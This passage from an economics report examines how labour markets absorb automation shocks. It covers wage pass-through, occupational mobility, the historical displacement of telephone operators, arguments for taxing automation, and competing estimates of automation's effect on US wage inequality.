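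Assumptions about workers' talent could matter more than σ. If suitability for an occupation raises output instead of only reducing effort, the part of the elasticity that does not depend on shared skills falls from 1.10 to 0.10. Pass-through to wages then ranges from 20 to 70 per cent, and is 60 to 65 per cent in the occupations most exposed to automation. Even the standard model gives 39 per cent.

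Fan therefore presents the baseline as a conservative estimate, and the wage data support that reading. The baseline assumes that everyone in an occupation earns the same, so the departure of less suitable workers cannot change average pay. In the survey, though, average pay in exposed occupations fell only half as much as the pay of individuals who stayed, partly because less productive workers left. This means that productivity does affect pay. Some of the gap may reflect general ability rather than fit with one occupation, so the truth probably lies between the two versions.

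The upper figures are fragile, however. They depend on the difference between θ and 1, which is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.23.

### Which occupations adjust through wages

Böhm and colleagues estimated their elasticities from German administrative records of workers' moves between occupations. They checked the estimates against occupational licensing and how much tasks differ between occupations, neither of which they had used in the estimation.

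According to *Understanding labor market adjustment in the age of automation* (2025), a study summary from the Institute of Labor Economics (IZA), large changes in the pay of doctors and teachers lead to little change in their numbers. A shift in demand for these occupations therefore mostly changes wages. In IT and administrative support, employment responds more to pay, so more of the adjustment comes from people entering or leaving. Some moves between occupations are common, such as from laboratory technician to nurse, but moves from manufacturing to coding are rare and often costly.

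The German results support Fan's central claim with a different kind of data from another country. Böhm and colleagues also find that automation tends to affect similar occupations at the same time, leaving workers with fewer alternatives. The two studies differ on occupations such as medicine, where long training and licences keep out people with similar skills. Demand for doctors could rise a lot without many displaced analysts entering the profession.

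The German study estimates supply elasticities from actual moves between occupations, and people move more often between occupations that are close, whatever makes them close. Fan's objection that the elasticities vary only because occupations have different shares of employment, not because some pairs are inherently closer substitutes, therefore seems too strong. A more serious limitation is that past moves reflect past conditions. Few factory workers in the data became programmers, but that does not show how many would if the pay gap doubled.

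Böhm and colleagues also project the effects of the latest automation technologies, using experts' assessments of what the technologies can do. According to IZA, they expect employment to grow in IT and construction, wages to rise in health and education, and wages to fall in manufacturing and some highly skilled occupations, including accounting and auditing. The IT projection needs particular caution because it depends on what the experts thought automation could do in software work.

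### What workers recover by moving

Pass-through describes what happens to an occupation's pay. The people who worked there before the shock can lose less than the occupation's pay falls, because some of them leave for better-paid work. The mobility gain is Fan's term for the part of the loss they recover by moving, averaged over those who leave and those who stay. Where automation lowered relative pay by 40 log points (33 per cent), the mobility gain was about 20 per cent of the loss, which reduced the average loss to 32 log points (27 per cent). Workers would recover about 27 per cent of an equally large loss from AI. The standard model gives a recovery of 30 per cent in both cases.

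Fan attributes the difference between the two technologies to cognitive skills being easier to transfer than manual ones, so a displaced data analyst has more alternatives than a displaced welder. That explanation depends on a gap between the cognitive and manual values of ρ that the data only weakly support.

These percentages also apply only to losses of about 40 log points. A larger pay gap leads more people to leave and gives each of them a larger benefit, so the gain grows roughly with the square of the gap. By this reasoning, people whose relative pay automation cut by 20 log points would recover only about a tenth of that loss.

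Fan estimates that between 1980 and 2010 the average gain from changing occupation in response to automation was 1.2 to 1.5 log points in each of eight groups of workers. These averages include the many workers in occupations that lost little. Black men, Hispanic men and Hispanic women held jobs more exposed to automation than white men did, but they did not recover noticeably more by moving. The standard model would overstate the gain for white men by 23 per cent and understate it for white women by 10 per cent.

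These long-run calculations leave out the cost of changing occupation. Retraining, a period without work or a move to another city would reduce the gain, and for some workers could cancel it.

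## Why does the speed of a shock matter?

The figure of nearly two-thirds absorption is for the long run. People take years to retrain, change career or retire, so a labour market that eventually absorbs most of a shock may absorb little of it at first. Workers' moves can roughly keep pace with a technology that spreads slowly, but if it spreads quickly, relative wages fall first and moves catch up later.

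### A toy model

In this illustration, the speed of adjustment is invented. Software takes over part of the clerks' work, as before, and the shock is eventually worth 30 per cent of their relative wages. The demand elasticity, σ, is 1.34. The supply elasticity, θ, is 2.45, the single value that reproduces Fan's average pass-through of 35 per cent for automation after allowing for clustering. In the long run the labour market therefore absorbs 65 per cent of the shock, and clerks' relative pay falls by 10.6 per cent.

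Let s be the size of the shock so far and a the part of it that departures have offset, both in percentage points of relative pay. Clerks' relative pay has then fallen by s − a. If that gap lasted, enough clerks would eventually leave to offset (θ/σ) × (s − a) points. Each year, however, people close only a fraction φ (phi) of the distance between last year's offset and this target:

a this year = a last year + φ × [(θ/σ) × (s − a this year) − a last year]

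This year's offset appears on both sides because departures also support this year's wage. Solving for it gives:

a this year = [(1 − φ) × a last year + φ × (θ/σ) × s] ÷ [1 + φ × θ/σ]

With φ = 0.1, this is 0.761 × last year's a + 0.1546 × s. The figures below assume the shock builds up evenly over four years.

| Year | Shock so far (s) | Offset by departures (a) | Fall in relative pay (s − a) |
|---|---|---|---|
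| 1 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 3.2 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 5.9 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 30.0 | 9.1 | 20.9 |

When the shock is complete, the labour market has absorbed about 30 per cent of it, and clerks' relative pay has fallen twice as far as it will in the long run. If the same shock builds up over 35 years, the labour market has absorbed about 59 per cent of it by completion, and clerks' relative pay is down by 12.4 per cent. The next table repeats the exercise with workers who adjust more slowly or more quickly.

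| Share of the gap closed each year (φ) | Absorbed on completion, 4-year shock | Absorbed on completion, 35-year shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 62% |

Workers in this model respond no more strongly to a slow shock than to a fast one. Four years in, departures have offset only 30 per cent of the shock so far, whether it takes four years or 35. But by then the 35-year shock amounts to 3.4 per cent of wages, compared with 30 per cent for the four-year shock, so clerks' relative pay is down by only 2.4 per cent. By year 35, workers have had time to react to most of the shock. After a four-year shock, they are still adjusting once it is complete. With φ = 0.1, absorption reaches 53 per cent four years after completion and 62 per cent after ten.

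For a clerk who never leaves, delayed adjustment costs about the same in total whether the shock is fast or slow. Compared with a market in which everyone adjusts at once, the four-year shock costs that clerk up to 10 extra points of relative pay in a year, while the 35-year shock never costs as much as 2. But the smaller loss lasts far longer, and over all years both add up to about 62% of a year's pay. The advantage of the slow shock is that each year's loss is small enough to cover from savings, and many of the people who would have borne it retire or choose other work in the meantime.

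The percentages depend on what workers are assumed to respond to. In the recursion above, they respond to the current wage, which overshoots its long-run level after a fast shock and so pushes more of them out. If they instead closed a tenth of the gap to the final resting point each year, absorption on completion would be about 15 per cent for the four-year shock and 48 per cent for the 35-year one. Absorption is still much higher under the slower shock, but a realistic speed of adjustment has to come from data on how people move.

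### Forward-looking workers

Fan's dynamic model replaces the invented φ with a decision that each worker makes every year. The worker draws a new set of suitabilities for all occupations, correlated across similar ones as in the long-run model, and compares the occupations by:

log wage + κ × log suitability + β × value of starting next year there − cost of switching

Here β is the weight on the future, which Fan sets at 0.96 a year. The cost of switching depends on the two occupations involved, is constant over time and is zero for anyone who stays in the same occupation. The parameter κ (kappa) measures how much suitability matters from one year to the next. When κ is high, this year's personal circumstances dominate the choice, and a pay gap changes few people's decisions.

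Adjustment is slow because each year only a few people in a declining occupation find a job elsewhere that is good enough to make switching worthwhile. Workers also look ahead, so a clerk who expects pay to keep falling may leave before it has fallen far, unlike the clerks in the toy model. Fan assumes that workers foresee the whole path of wages once a shock begins. That is optimistic about how well the labour market adjusts, since few people in 2026 could know what their occupation will pay in 2035.

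Most of this model and its methods come from two earlier studies of trade. The model of yearly choices with switching costs, and the method for estimating it, come from *Trade Shocks and Labor Adjustment* (Artuç, Chaudhuri and McLaren, 2010). Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) showed how to compute counterfactuals without first measuring every switching cost. Observed moves between occupations already reflect those costs, and if the costs are constant, they cancel in a comparison of the counterfactual with the actual world, so data on employment and moves are enough. Fan adds the correlation between similar occupations.

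### How strongly yearly moves respond to pay

The short-run elasticity, θ/κ, measures how yearly moves between occupations respond to relative wages. People also move because of what they expect later, and the data don't record expectations, so the elasticity is hard to estimate. The method from the 2010 study infers expectations from the following year's choices. Next year, care work will pay the same to someone who starts the year as a clerk as to someone who starts it as a carer. If a much larger share of carers than of clerks chooses care work, the difference reflects the switching cost and how much better off carers are to begin with. Subtracting this difference leaves the response to this year's pay.

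Fan used the 1976 to 2019 March supplements of the Current Population Survey, the official US household survey. Because the sample is too small to track moves between 306 occupations, Fan sorted them into 15 groups with similar skills. Four versions of the estimate range from 0.063 to 0.080, with standard errors of about 0.02, and the model uses 0.07.

This effect is small. If 100 of every 10,000 clerks become carers in a normal year, paying carers 10 per cent more for one year would raise the number to about 101. A clerk who never expected to move again would value a permanent gain 25 times as much, because 1/(1 − 0.96) is 25. Even so, the number would rise only to about 118, leaving nearly 99 per cent of clerks where they were. These calculations leave out the extra moves between similar occupations, which the correlation accounts for separately.

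The estimate is much lower than the one in the 2010 trade study. Fan attributes the gap mainly to the correction for similarity, which removes a large part of the response, and partly to the grouping of occupations. A move from data analysis to market research probably stays within one group and so isn't counted. This matters less if the technology affects both occupations, because workers would then have to change groups to escape it. The sampling error is a larger concern. Two standard errors either side of 0.07 give a range from about 0.03 to 0.11, and at the faster end the labour market would absorb noticeably more of a shock in its first years.

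The elasticity is also an average over more than four decades. According to Brookings' *Robotization and occupational mobility* (2026), Americans became less likely to change occupations between 2000 and 2015. If that reflects higher barriers and not just fewer reasons to move, the average overstates how fast people would adjust now.

Two simplifications in the model make moving look more rewarding than it is. Workers draw new suitabilities every year, so a clerk with 20 years' experience is as likely as anyone else to discover a talent for another job. Fan acknowledges that experienced workers would lose more by leaving if their suitability were permanent, but modelling this would require long histories for very many people. The model also infers the benefit of moving from the share of workers who stay. Since moves respond so weakly to pay, each extra departure implies a large gain. A 1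 per cent fall in the corrected probability of staying counts the same as a 14 per cent rise in that year's pay.

Under these assumptions, the labour market would at first absorb a much smaller share of a rapid AI shock than it has of the slow automation since 1985.

### New workers instead of movers

Workers in Fan's dynamic model live forever, and changing occupation is as hard for a 22-year-old as for a 55-year-old. In practice, an occupation can also shrink without anyone switching, as older workers retire and school-leavers choose other jobs.

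The pace of this process has a natural limit. According to Lehr and Restrepo's *Optimal Gradualism* (2024), new generations replace about 2 per cent of the US workforce each year. At that rate, newcomers make up about 8 per cent of the workforce after four years and half of it after 35. In the toy model, clerks' relative employment must eventually fall by 26 per cent. If no newcomer became a clerk, retirement alone could produce this fall in about 13 years. Within four years, it could produce less than a third of the fall, and the rest would require mid-career clerks to change occupation.

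Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar modelled these two kinds of adjustment in *Technological transitions with skill heterogeneity across generations*, later published as *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (2024). Workers within a generation move between jobs using the skills they have, while new generations acquire different skills. The model is based on a standard account of business investment, in which a firm builds more machines when a machine is worth more than it costs. Similarly, a new generation invests in a skill when the extra lifetime earnings exceed the cost of learning it.

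How unequal and how slow the transition is depends on how specific the technology's skills are and how much they cost to learn. If few existing workers can use the technology, pay for those who can rises sharply, and the gap stays open until better-prepared generations arrive. If training is cheap, young people respond strongly, so more of the adjustment happens across generations and takes decades to complete. A transition can therefore be slow because young people adapt readily, as well as because existing workers struggle to adapt, and the first few years of data understate how far the labour market will adjust.

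A bad start can harm young people's careers despite their flexibility. In *Path Dependence in the Labor Market*, Bruhn, Fabian and colleagues (2025) studied young adults who were not headed for college, using cut-offs that steered similar people into different occupations. Typical pay in those occupations explained over 60 per cent of the differences in how the groups later fared, and gains in typical pay translated roughly one for one into later economic success. If a sudden shock closes good entry-level jobs before other good ones appear, people who start work in those years may be worse off for much of their careers.

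### What happened to telephone operators

In a rare historical case, technology eliminated most telephone operators' jobs almost overnight. Until the late 1910s, operators connected American calls by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all of them were young, white, American-born women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the dominant telephone company and the country's largest employer, installed mechanical switches in exchanges serving over half of the US network, so customers could dial calls themselves. In smaller cities, it usually switched all customers at once.

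Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that converted to mechanical telephone switching by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. The main reason for conversion was the size of the local network, but the timing was partly accidental, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the machines from other local changes. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, converted in 1939.

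After a city converted, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent, eliminating about 2 per cent of young women's jobs there. Because operators stayed in the job only briefly, the change may have eliminated a potential first job for 10 to 15 per cent of the age groups in which the work was most common.

The women who were already operators fared badly. Feigenbaum and Gross followed them to the next census, using genealogical records to trace those who had changed their names on marriage. Ten years later, operators from converted cities were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be in the job than similar operators elsewhere, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job. Women from converted cities who were still working were in occupations that typically paid about 5 per cent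 less than those they would otherwise have reached. Very few found other work in the telephone industry. Some moved away, even though few people then expected women to have long careers.

A 1933 government survey found that, of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company a year after losing their jobs and 33 worked elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. Many had spent time unemployed, and many earned less than before.

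Younger women who reached working age after the conversion did much better. Their employment rate barely changed (0.03 percentage points), and there is no sign that more of them stayed in school or married early. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share in secretarial jobs rose by 0.5 and the share in restaurants by 0.8. Secretarial jobs paid about as much as operator jobs, but restaurant jobs paid less, and the youngest women were the most likely to take them. The typical pay of the occupations that women aged 16 to 20 entered fell by about 2 per cent.

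The finding of no effect on employment is uncertain, because Feigenbaum and Gross can rule out a fall as large as the whole loss of operator jobs only at slightly above the 10 per cent significance level. They attribute the recovery to growing demand elsewhere. Much of the new secretarial work appeared in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that firms found new uses for newly available workers. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and where demand was low because of the Great Depression, so it depended on employers being ready to hire.

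The operators' experience supports the division between entrants and incumbents. Newcomers lost little, while older workers bore much of the shock by taking lower-paying jobs or leaving work. This experience is probably an optimistic guide to a rapid AI shock. Each conversion was sudden, but AT&T took nearly 60 years to convert the whole country. The job losses were also confined to one occupation, so a displaced operator could become a secretary in the same city or an operator in another. A technology that affects many office jobs across the country at once would remove both options.

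### Can adoption be too fast?

Firms decide how quickly to adopt a technology, but workers bear the losses when they need a decade to adjust. Lehr and Restrepo ask whether governments should therefore slow adoption. In their model, machines can do some jobs more cheaply each year, so pay in those jobs falls with the cost of the machine, and workers leave them at a constant rate. Everyone is better off in the end, but workers in the disrupted jobs first go through years of lower pay.

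Lehr and Restrepo base their estimate of how quickly workers leave disrupted jobs on research by Cortes (2016) on routine jobs, such as clerical and production work. People who held these jobs in 1985 saw their pay grow by 16 per cent less by 2007 than comparable workers did, which was about 70 per cent of the relative fall in pay in the jobs themselves. The loss could be that large only if few people left. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that workers left disrupted routine jobs at 2.7 per cent a year. If new generations replace another 2 per cent a year, about 83 per cent of the original places would remain after four years and 19 per cent after 35.

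Without any policy, the automation of routine jobs raised the welfare of other workers by 8 per cent, measured as the equivalent change in lifetime consumption. It lowered the welfare of the disrupted workers by 1 to 3 per cent, because their income dropped by 12 per cent between 1985 and 2000 and did not recover until 2025.

Lehr and Restrepo recommend a temporary tax on the machines. A tax that makes a machine 10 per cent more expensive to use keeps pay 10 per cent higher in the jobs it competes with. The best tax starts at 7 to 16 per cent, depending on whether workers can borrow and share risks, and falls as people leave those jobs. It raises the welfare of disrupted workers by 2 to 4 percentage points, enough to turn their loss into a gain, and lowers everyone else's by 1 to 2 points. When workers can save, the best policy holds automation back entirely for four or five years, which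 amounts to announcing the technology in advance so that people can put money aside and look for other work.

By keeping pay higher in disrupted jobs, the tax weakens workers' incentive to leave them. If workers respond to incentives, the government should therefore phase the tax out sooner and, in some versions of the model, even subsidise automation later. Payments aimed directly at the people affected would be better than any tax because they wouldn't discourage useful machines, but those people are hard to identify. The main US programme for workers displaced by trade, Trade Adjustment Assistance, replaced less than one cent of each dollar of earnings lost to import competition. General income support reaches everyone with a low income, whatever the cause. Lehr and Restrepo find that the existing US safety net makes the best tax smaller and shorter but does not remove the case for it.

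Slowing the use of a technology with a small tax does less harm than slowing its invention. A 1 per cent tax on machines deters only firms for which the machine was barely cheaper than a worker, so society gives up almost nothing, and the government keeps the revenue. If machines instead become 1 per cent less productive, every machine in use consumes more resources to do the same work, and nobody collects the difference. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that if automation technology had advanced 50 per cent more slowly, welfare would have been 0.42 per cent lower on average, even with no tax in place. With the best tax in place, faster progress always raises welfare in their model.

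The estimate of 0.42 per cent is based on a technology that spread over about 20 years and may not apply to a faster one. In the model, faster progress is most likely to help when workers move quickly, the gap in living standards between the two groups is small and the technology improves slowly at first. A shock that reached full size by 2030 would not meet the last condition and probably would not meet the others.

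Lehr and Restrepo also apply their approach to Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by more than a third within two years of 1990. With workers leaving the newly exposed industries at about 3 per cent a year, the best policy would have kept a quarter of the original tariffs in place ten years later. Workers would have had to leave at about 20 per cent a year to justify the speed of the actual reform.

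In that argument, automation is efficient and the tax is a way to share its gains. Beraja and Zorzi (2023) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that fast automation is inefficient, because displaced workers find new jobs slowly and can borrow little while they look. Suppose automating costs a group of clerks $100 this year and yields $106 next year. If the interest rate is 4 per cent, the firm goes ahead. But a clerk who has just lost income and cannot borrow may need $115 next year to make up for losing $100 today, so the project would be bad for that clerk even if the whole $106 were paid out in wages. Firms automate too early because they put less weight on the present than the workers they displace.

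Even a government that cared only about efficiency would therefore tax automation. In the model's quantitative version, Beraja and Zorzi find that automation should be considerably slower than firms would choose and that slowing it raises welfare by 4 per cent. The gains remain large even with generous social insurance. *Slowing down automation may have economic benefits* (Olson, 2022), a news release on the research, summarises the recommendation as halving the speed of automation.

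The 4 per cent gain and the 0.42 per cent loss are compatible because the gain comes from making firms adopt an available technology more slowly, while the loss comes from having a worse technology. The disagreement is about how badly markets serve displaced workers. If most of them have savings, partners with jobs or access to credit, the efficiency argument for slowing adoption weakens and only the case for sharing the gains is left. Lehr and Restrepo cite evidence that the median US household had liquid savings of only $1,714 in 2010, which suggests that many workers do face borrowing limits.

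Both arguments assume that a government can tell which technologies replace workers and tax only those. A welding robot is easier to classify than an AI system that takes over some of an analyst's tasks and helps with others. Lehr and Restrepo also leave out what firms learn by using a new technology. If early adopters' experience makes the technology cheaper for other firms, adoption may already be too slow, and the calculated tax would have to be weighed against a subsidy.

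## What would wages look like had automation not occurred?

A tax on machines is worth its cost only if automation substantially reduced the earnings of the workers it displaced. To estimate that loss, economists have to model what wages would have been without automation, and the result depends on which changes they remove from the actual history and how they assume employers set pay.

### Taking automation out of the record

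Fan first estimates how far relative pay fell each year from 1985 in occupations exposed to automation. Fan then uses the model of yearly moves between occupations to find the sequence of demand shocks that would have produced exactly this fall, given how slowly people change occupation. Finally, Fan sets those shocks to zero and solves the model again from 1985.

In the clerks' example, relative pay fell by 9 per cent, which the model reproduces with a shock of 30 per cent. When the model is solved without that shock, about 14 former clerks return from care work and the pay gap closes. The real calculation also has to track who would have moved in each year, because without automation people would have had different expectations as well as different wages.

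Fan estimates the wage gap from survey data and then chooses shocks to match it, so the model cannot be used to confirm that automation lowered anyone's pay. It does provide estimates of the size of the shock behind the wage change, the share of that shock that moving absorbed, and the value to workers of being able to move.

### The run from 1985

According to Fan, automation opened a relative wage gap of up to 50 per cent between occupations in which machines could do every task and those in which they could do none. Pay diverged by a similar amount, 60 log points (45 per cent), among people followed within the same occupation.

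Few occupations are near either extreme, so most gaps are much smaller. Textile machine operators are 51 per cent exposed and economists 31 per cent. If the wage loss is proportional to exposure, automation lowered the operators' pay by about 12 log points, or 11 per cent, relative to the economists'.

On average, employment shifts absorbed roughly two-thirds of the fall in relative demand, and the remaining third lowered relative wages. This split is almost the same as in the long-run model because adoption was gradual.

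We can check whether a shock of this size is plausible with a rough calculation. Textile machine operators lost about 31 log points of pay relative to an unexposed occupation. If that was a third of the shock, the whole shock was about 92 log points of wages. Multiplying by σ, or 1.34, gives a fall of 123 log points in the share of tasks that operators perform, or a loss of about 70 per cent of their tasks. Yet ChatGPT judged that machines could do only 51 per cent of those tasks.

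One explanation is that the ratings understate what the machines could do. Another is that something else, such as imports or the decline of unions, cut pay and employment in the same occupations, and the method counted it as automation. A third is that the pay estimate is too large. Average pay fell by only 30 log points for a fully exposed occupation. That would imply that operators lost about 46 per cent of their tasks, which is within the limit that ChatGPT set. But those averages probably understate the loss in pay, because less productive workers left.

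### Why moving offsets more in this run

Moving between occupations offset about half of workers' wage losses in the run from 1985, while in the long-run model it offset 20 per cent for the workers with the largest losses. The difference comes mainly from how Fan treats talent.

In the long-run model, each person's suitability for each occupation never changes. Suppose an assembler scores 1.3 for assembly and 1.0 for care work, and both jobs pay the same. If assembly pay falls by 20 per cent, assembly is still worth 1.04 to this worker and care work 1.0, so the worker stays and takes the whole cut. Most people in an occupation are there because it suits them, and they would lose that advantage by leaving.

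In the yearly model, the same assembler might draw 1.0 for assembly and 1.2 for care work next year, and would then lose only the cost of switching by leaving. Over 30 years, most people get at least one such draw.

Timing also matters because workers in the model look ahead. The prospect of better-paid work elsewhere benefits them as soon as the shock begins, while the cut to their pay builds up over decades.

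Because of these yearly draws, the long-run figure of half is probably too high for experienced workers. It is too low for young people, who have not yet built up an advantage in one occupation and can easily choose another. For a mid-career worker, 20 per cent is a better guide, though it excludes any cost of changing occupation.

### Losses by race and sex

Fan also calculates how much each of the eight groups of workers would have lost between 1980 and 2010 if everybody had kept their 1980 occupation, and how much they regained by changing occupation. The figures are in log points, which at this size are almost the same as percentages.

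| Group | Extra loss without moving, compared with white men | Gain from moving | Extra loss after moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| White women | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Black men | 5.2 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Black women | 3.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Hispanic men | 4.5 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Hispanic women | 4.2 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Other men | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Other women | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Because moving helped every group by a similar amount, it barely narrowed the differences between them. Black men would have lost 5.2 points more than white men without it and lost 5.0 points more with it. Hispanic women ended up slightly further behind white men because they gained less from moving.

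The table compares every group with white men because the method estimates only relative wages. White men's loss is unknown, so nobody can calculate from these figures what share of its loss each group recovered. Fan also applies the same wage effect to all groups within an occupation. If employers automated the jobs of Black machine operators first, or paid them less after the machines arrived, the true gaps would be larger than estimated.

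### Groups of workers instead of occupations

The best-known estimate of automation's effect on American wages follows groups of people and does not need a model of how they choose occupations. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) and its supplement calculate how many of its tasks each of the 500 demographic groups described earlier lost to machines between 1980 and 2016.

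No survey records lost tasks, so they inferred them from the labour share, which is the part of an industry's income that goes to workers. When a machine takes over a task, the money that used to pay a worker goes to the machine's owner, and the labour share falls. For each industry, they multiplied three numbers:

task loss = share of the group's wages earned in the industry × the group's relative specialisation in routine jobs there × percentage fall in the industry's labour share

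Relative specialisation is the share of the group's wages in that industry that comes from routine jobs, divided by the same share for all workers in the industry. The group's total loss is the sum of the results for every industry.

Suppose one group of workers earns 40 per cent of its wages in car manufacturing and the rest in hospitals. Automation has cut the labour share by 30 per cent in car manufacturing and left it unchanged in hospitals. In car manufacturing, routine jobs provide 60 per cent of the group's wages but 40 per cent of all workers' wages, so the group's relative specialisation in routine jobs is 1.5. It has therefore lost 18 per cent of its tasks (0.4 × 1.5 × 30). A group of graduates with the same split between industries but a relative specialisation of 0.25 has lost 3 per cent. If each 1 per cent of lost tasks lowers relative wages by about 1.2 per cent, as Acemoglu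 and colleagues later estimated, the 15-point difference has lowered the first group's pay by about 18 per cent relative to the graduates'.

The measure assumes that machines replace workers only in routine tasks, and that all groups within an industry lose those tasks at the same rate. It also assumes that a falling labour share reflects automation. Employers gaining power over pay would also lower the labour share, so Acemoglu and Restrepo repeat the exercise using only the part of the fall they can attribute to automation.

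They also had to show that the combination of doing routine work and being in an industry that automated matters. They therefore control separately for how much a group specialises in routine jobs, for its presence in industries where the labour share fell, and for whether its industries grew or shrank. Otherwise, a group that worked in a declining industry could appear to have lost tasks to machines when it had not.

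Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the American wage structure since 1980 came from relative wage declines among groups that did routine work in rapidly automating industries. "Wage structure" here means the differences in average pay between the 500 groups. The estimate leaves out inequality within groups, for example between a chief executive and a middle manager of the same age and education, which accounts for much of the rise in inequality.

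### From a regression to a full history

These percentages come from a regression, a statistical comparison of groups that lost many tasks with groups that lost few. The comparison alone cannot show what wages would be without automation. It misses anything that changed every group's pay equally, including the gain from higher productivity. Automation also affected the groups that lost few tasks, because displaced workers competed with them for other work.

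Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore put the task losses into a model of the whole economy and add the missing effects. They start with each group's own losses, then add the productivity effect. Next they add the shift in spending between industries as the prices of automated goods fall, which helps some groups and hurts others. Finally, they add what they call ripple effects, the competition from displaced workers, which mostly affects groups with similar education, industries and occupations.

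Ripple effects in their model play the same role as movement between similar occupations in Fan's. With every effect included, automation still explains about half of the changes in relative wages between the groups, and it raises productivity only modestly.

The two methods agree that automation widened wage gaps, although one uses ChatGPT's ratings and pay by occupation and the other uses industry accounts and pay by demographic group. This agreement is partly reassuring, but both methods cover the same decades of the American labour market, so a force other than automation that hurt routine workers could bias both results.

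### Computers

Automation as defined here includes software, but office computers made some workers more productive as well as replacing people. *Changes in Between-Group Inequality* (Burstein, Morales and Vogel, 2019) estimates how this affected US pay between 1984 and 2003.

Burstein and colleagues base their method on who uses a computer at work. If graduates use computers more than non-graduates in the same occupation, then in the model this is because they have a comparative advantage with them, so better or cheaper computers raise graduates' pay relative to others'. The researchers used government surveys from several years to track the spread of computers among workers of the same kind in the same occupation, and from this they estimated how much more useful computers had become. They then held the usefulness of computers at its 1984 level and recalculated wages.

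Computers alone account for about 60 per cent of the rise in graduates' pay relative to non-graduates' over those years. Together with changing demand for occupations, they account for about 80 per cent.

These shares cannot be added to Acemoglu and Restrepo's, because they explain different outcomes over different periods and the technologies overlap. The mechanisms also differ. In the 2022 paper, a machine takes a task from a worker, while in Burstein and colleagues' model, a computer is a tool that some people use better than others. Removing computers from history would therefore give clerks back their tasks and also take a productive tool away from graduates.

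### What happened to individual workers

Averages for groups and occupations hide what happened to individual workers. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) followed workers through US Social Security earnings records from 1978 to 2016. They linked these records to the Current Population Survey to identify each person's occupation before a new technology arrived, so they could measure later earnings even if the person changed employer, industry or occupation.

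They measured technology through patents. GPT-4, a language model, classed each task in an occupation as routine or non-routine. Software then compared the task descriptions with the texts of breakthrough patents, which differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones. A patent counted as labour-saving if its text was similar to the descriptions of an occupation's routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting if it was similar to those of its non-routine tasks. This measure covers much more than robots, which make up less than 0.3 per cent of American equipment spending, according to research they cite.

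Labour-saving technologies lowered the earnings of exposed workers in factories and offices, with and without degrees, at all ages and pay levels. Individual workers' earnings fell much more than average earnings in their occupation and industry, which supports Fan's finding that departures hide part of the loss. More than half of the effect came from people whose earnings dropped sharply when they changed employer, most of whom had probably lost their jobs. In Fan's model, by contrast, people leave an occupation only because they expect to do better elsewhere.

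Labour-augmenting technologies raised the total wages that employers paid in the affected occupations, mostly because they hired more people. New entrants earned more, but existing workers earned somewhat less, especially if they were older or better paid than their colleagues. Kogan and colleagues take this as a sign that the new tools made some old skills worthless.

The technology raised the earnings of other workers in the same industry whose tasks it did not affect. Without these inventions, the exposed workers would have earned more and many of their colleagues would have earned less.

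Inventors may respond to the state of the labour market, so Kogan and colleagues also predicted patents from earlier breakthroughs in other fields of technology, and got similar estimates. European evidence is more mixed. Two of the studies Kogan and colleagues review find that automation hurt production workers, especially older ones. Another, on robots in Germany, finds that existing workers gained while new entrants lost.

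### Technology or bargaining power?

Many economists doubt that most workers would have been much better off without automation. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank that favours stronger unions, blames slow wage growth on policy. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, point out that since the late 1970s only the best-paid tenth of American workers have seen their wages grow at close to the rate of productivity. They attribute this to the decline of unions, a federal minimum wage that lost value, and governments that tolerated high unemployment. They argue that the typical worker's pay would have grown even less without technological progress. EPI (2026) repeated the case in May, adding that opinion had shifted towards its view "until AI".

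Part of the disagreement is about how employers set pay. In the models of Fan and of Acemoglu and Restrepo, labour markets are competitive, so a fall in an occupation's relative pay and employment means that employers want less of its labour. Bivens and Zipperer object that changing jobs is difficult, which lets employers pay less than they would in a competitive market. Wages can then change without any change in demand.

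The objection matters for the clerks' example. Suppose that no software arrives, but the clerks' union collapses and employers cut clerks' relative pay by 9 per cent. Clerks leave for care work as before, and their relative employment falls by 28 per cent. An economist using the competitive model's formula would wrongly infer a 30 per cent fall in demand. Fan treats falling pay and employment as the sign of a fall in demand, but a rise in employers' power can also cause both.

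Bivens and Zipperer also compare the pace of technological change with what happened to workers, and some of these comparisons are stronger than others.

They calculate the share of jobs that shifted between occupations in each decade. It was 12 to 13 per cent between 1940 and 1980, about 9 per cent in the 1980s and 1990s, and about 6 per cent after 2000. They argue that the share should have risen if technology had displaced many more people than before. But it includes movement for any reason, including the departure of millions of Americans from farms before 1980. So while it can show that upheaval did not increase overall, it cannot show that automation left pay unchanged in the occupations it affected, particularly if people who could not easily move took lower wages instead.

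Productivity, which Bivens and Zipperer regard as the best measure of technology, also grew slowly, at about 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. This is weak evidence against automation, because wide wage gaps and slow productivity growth can occur together when machines are only slightly cheaper than workers, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates.

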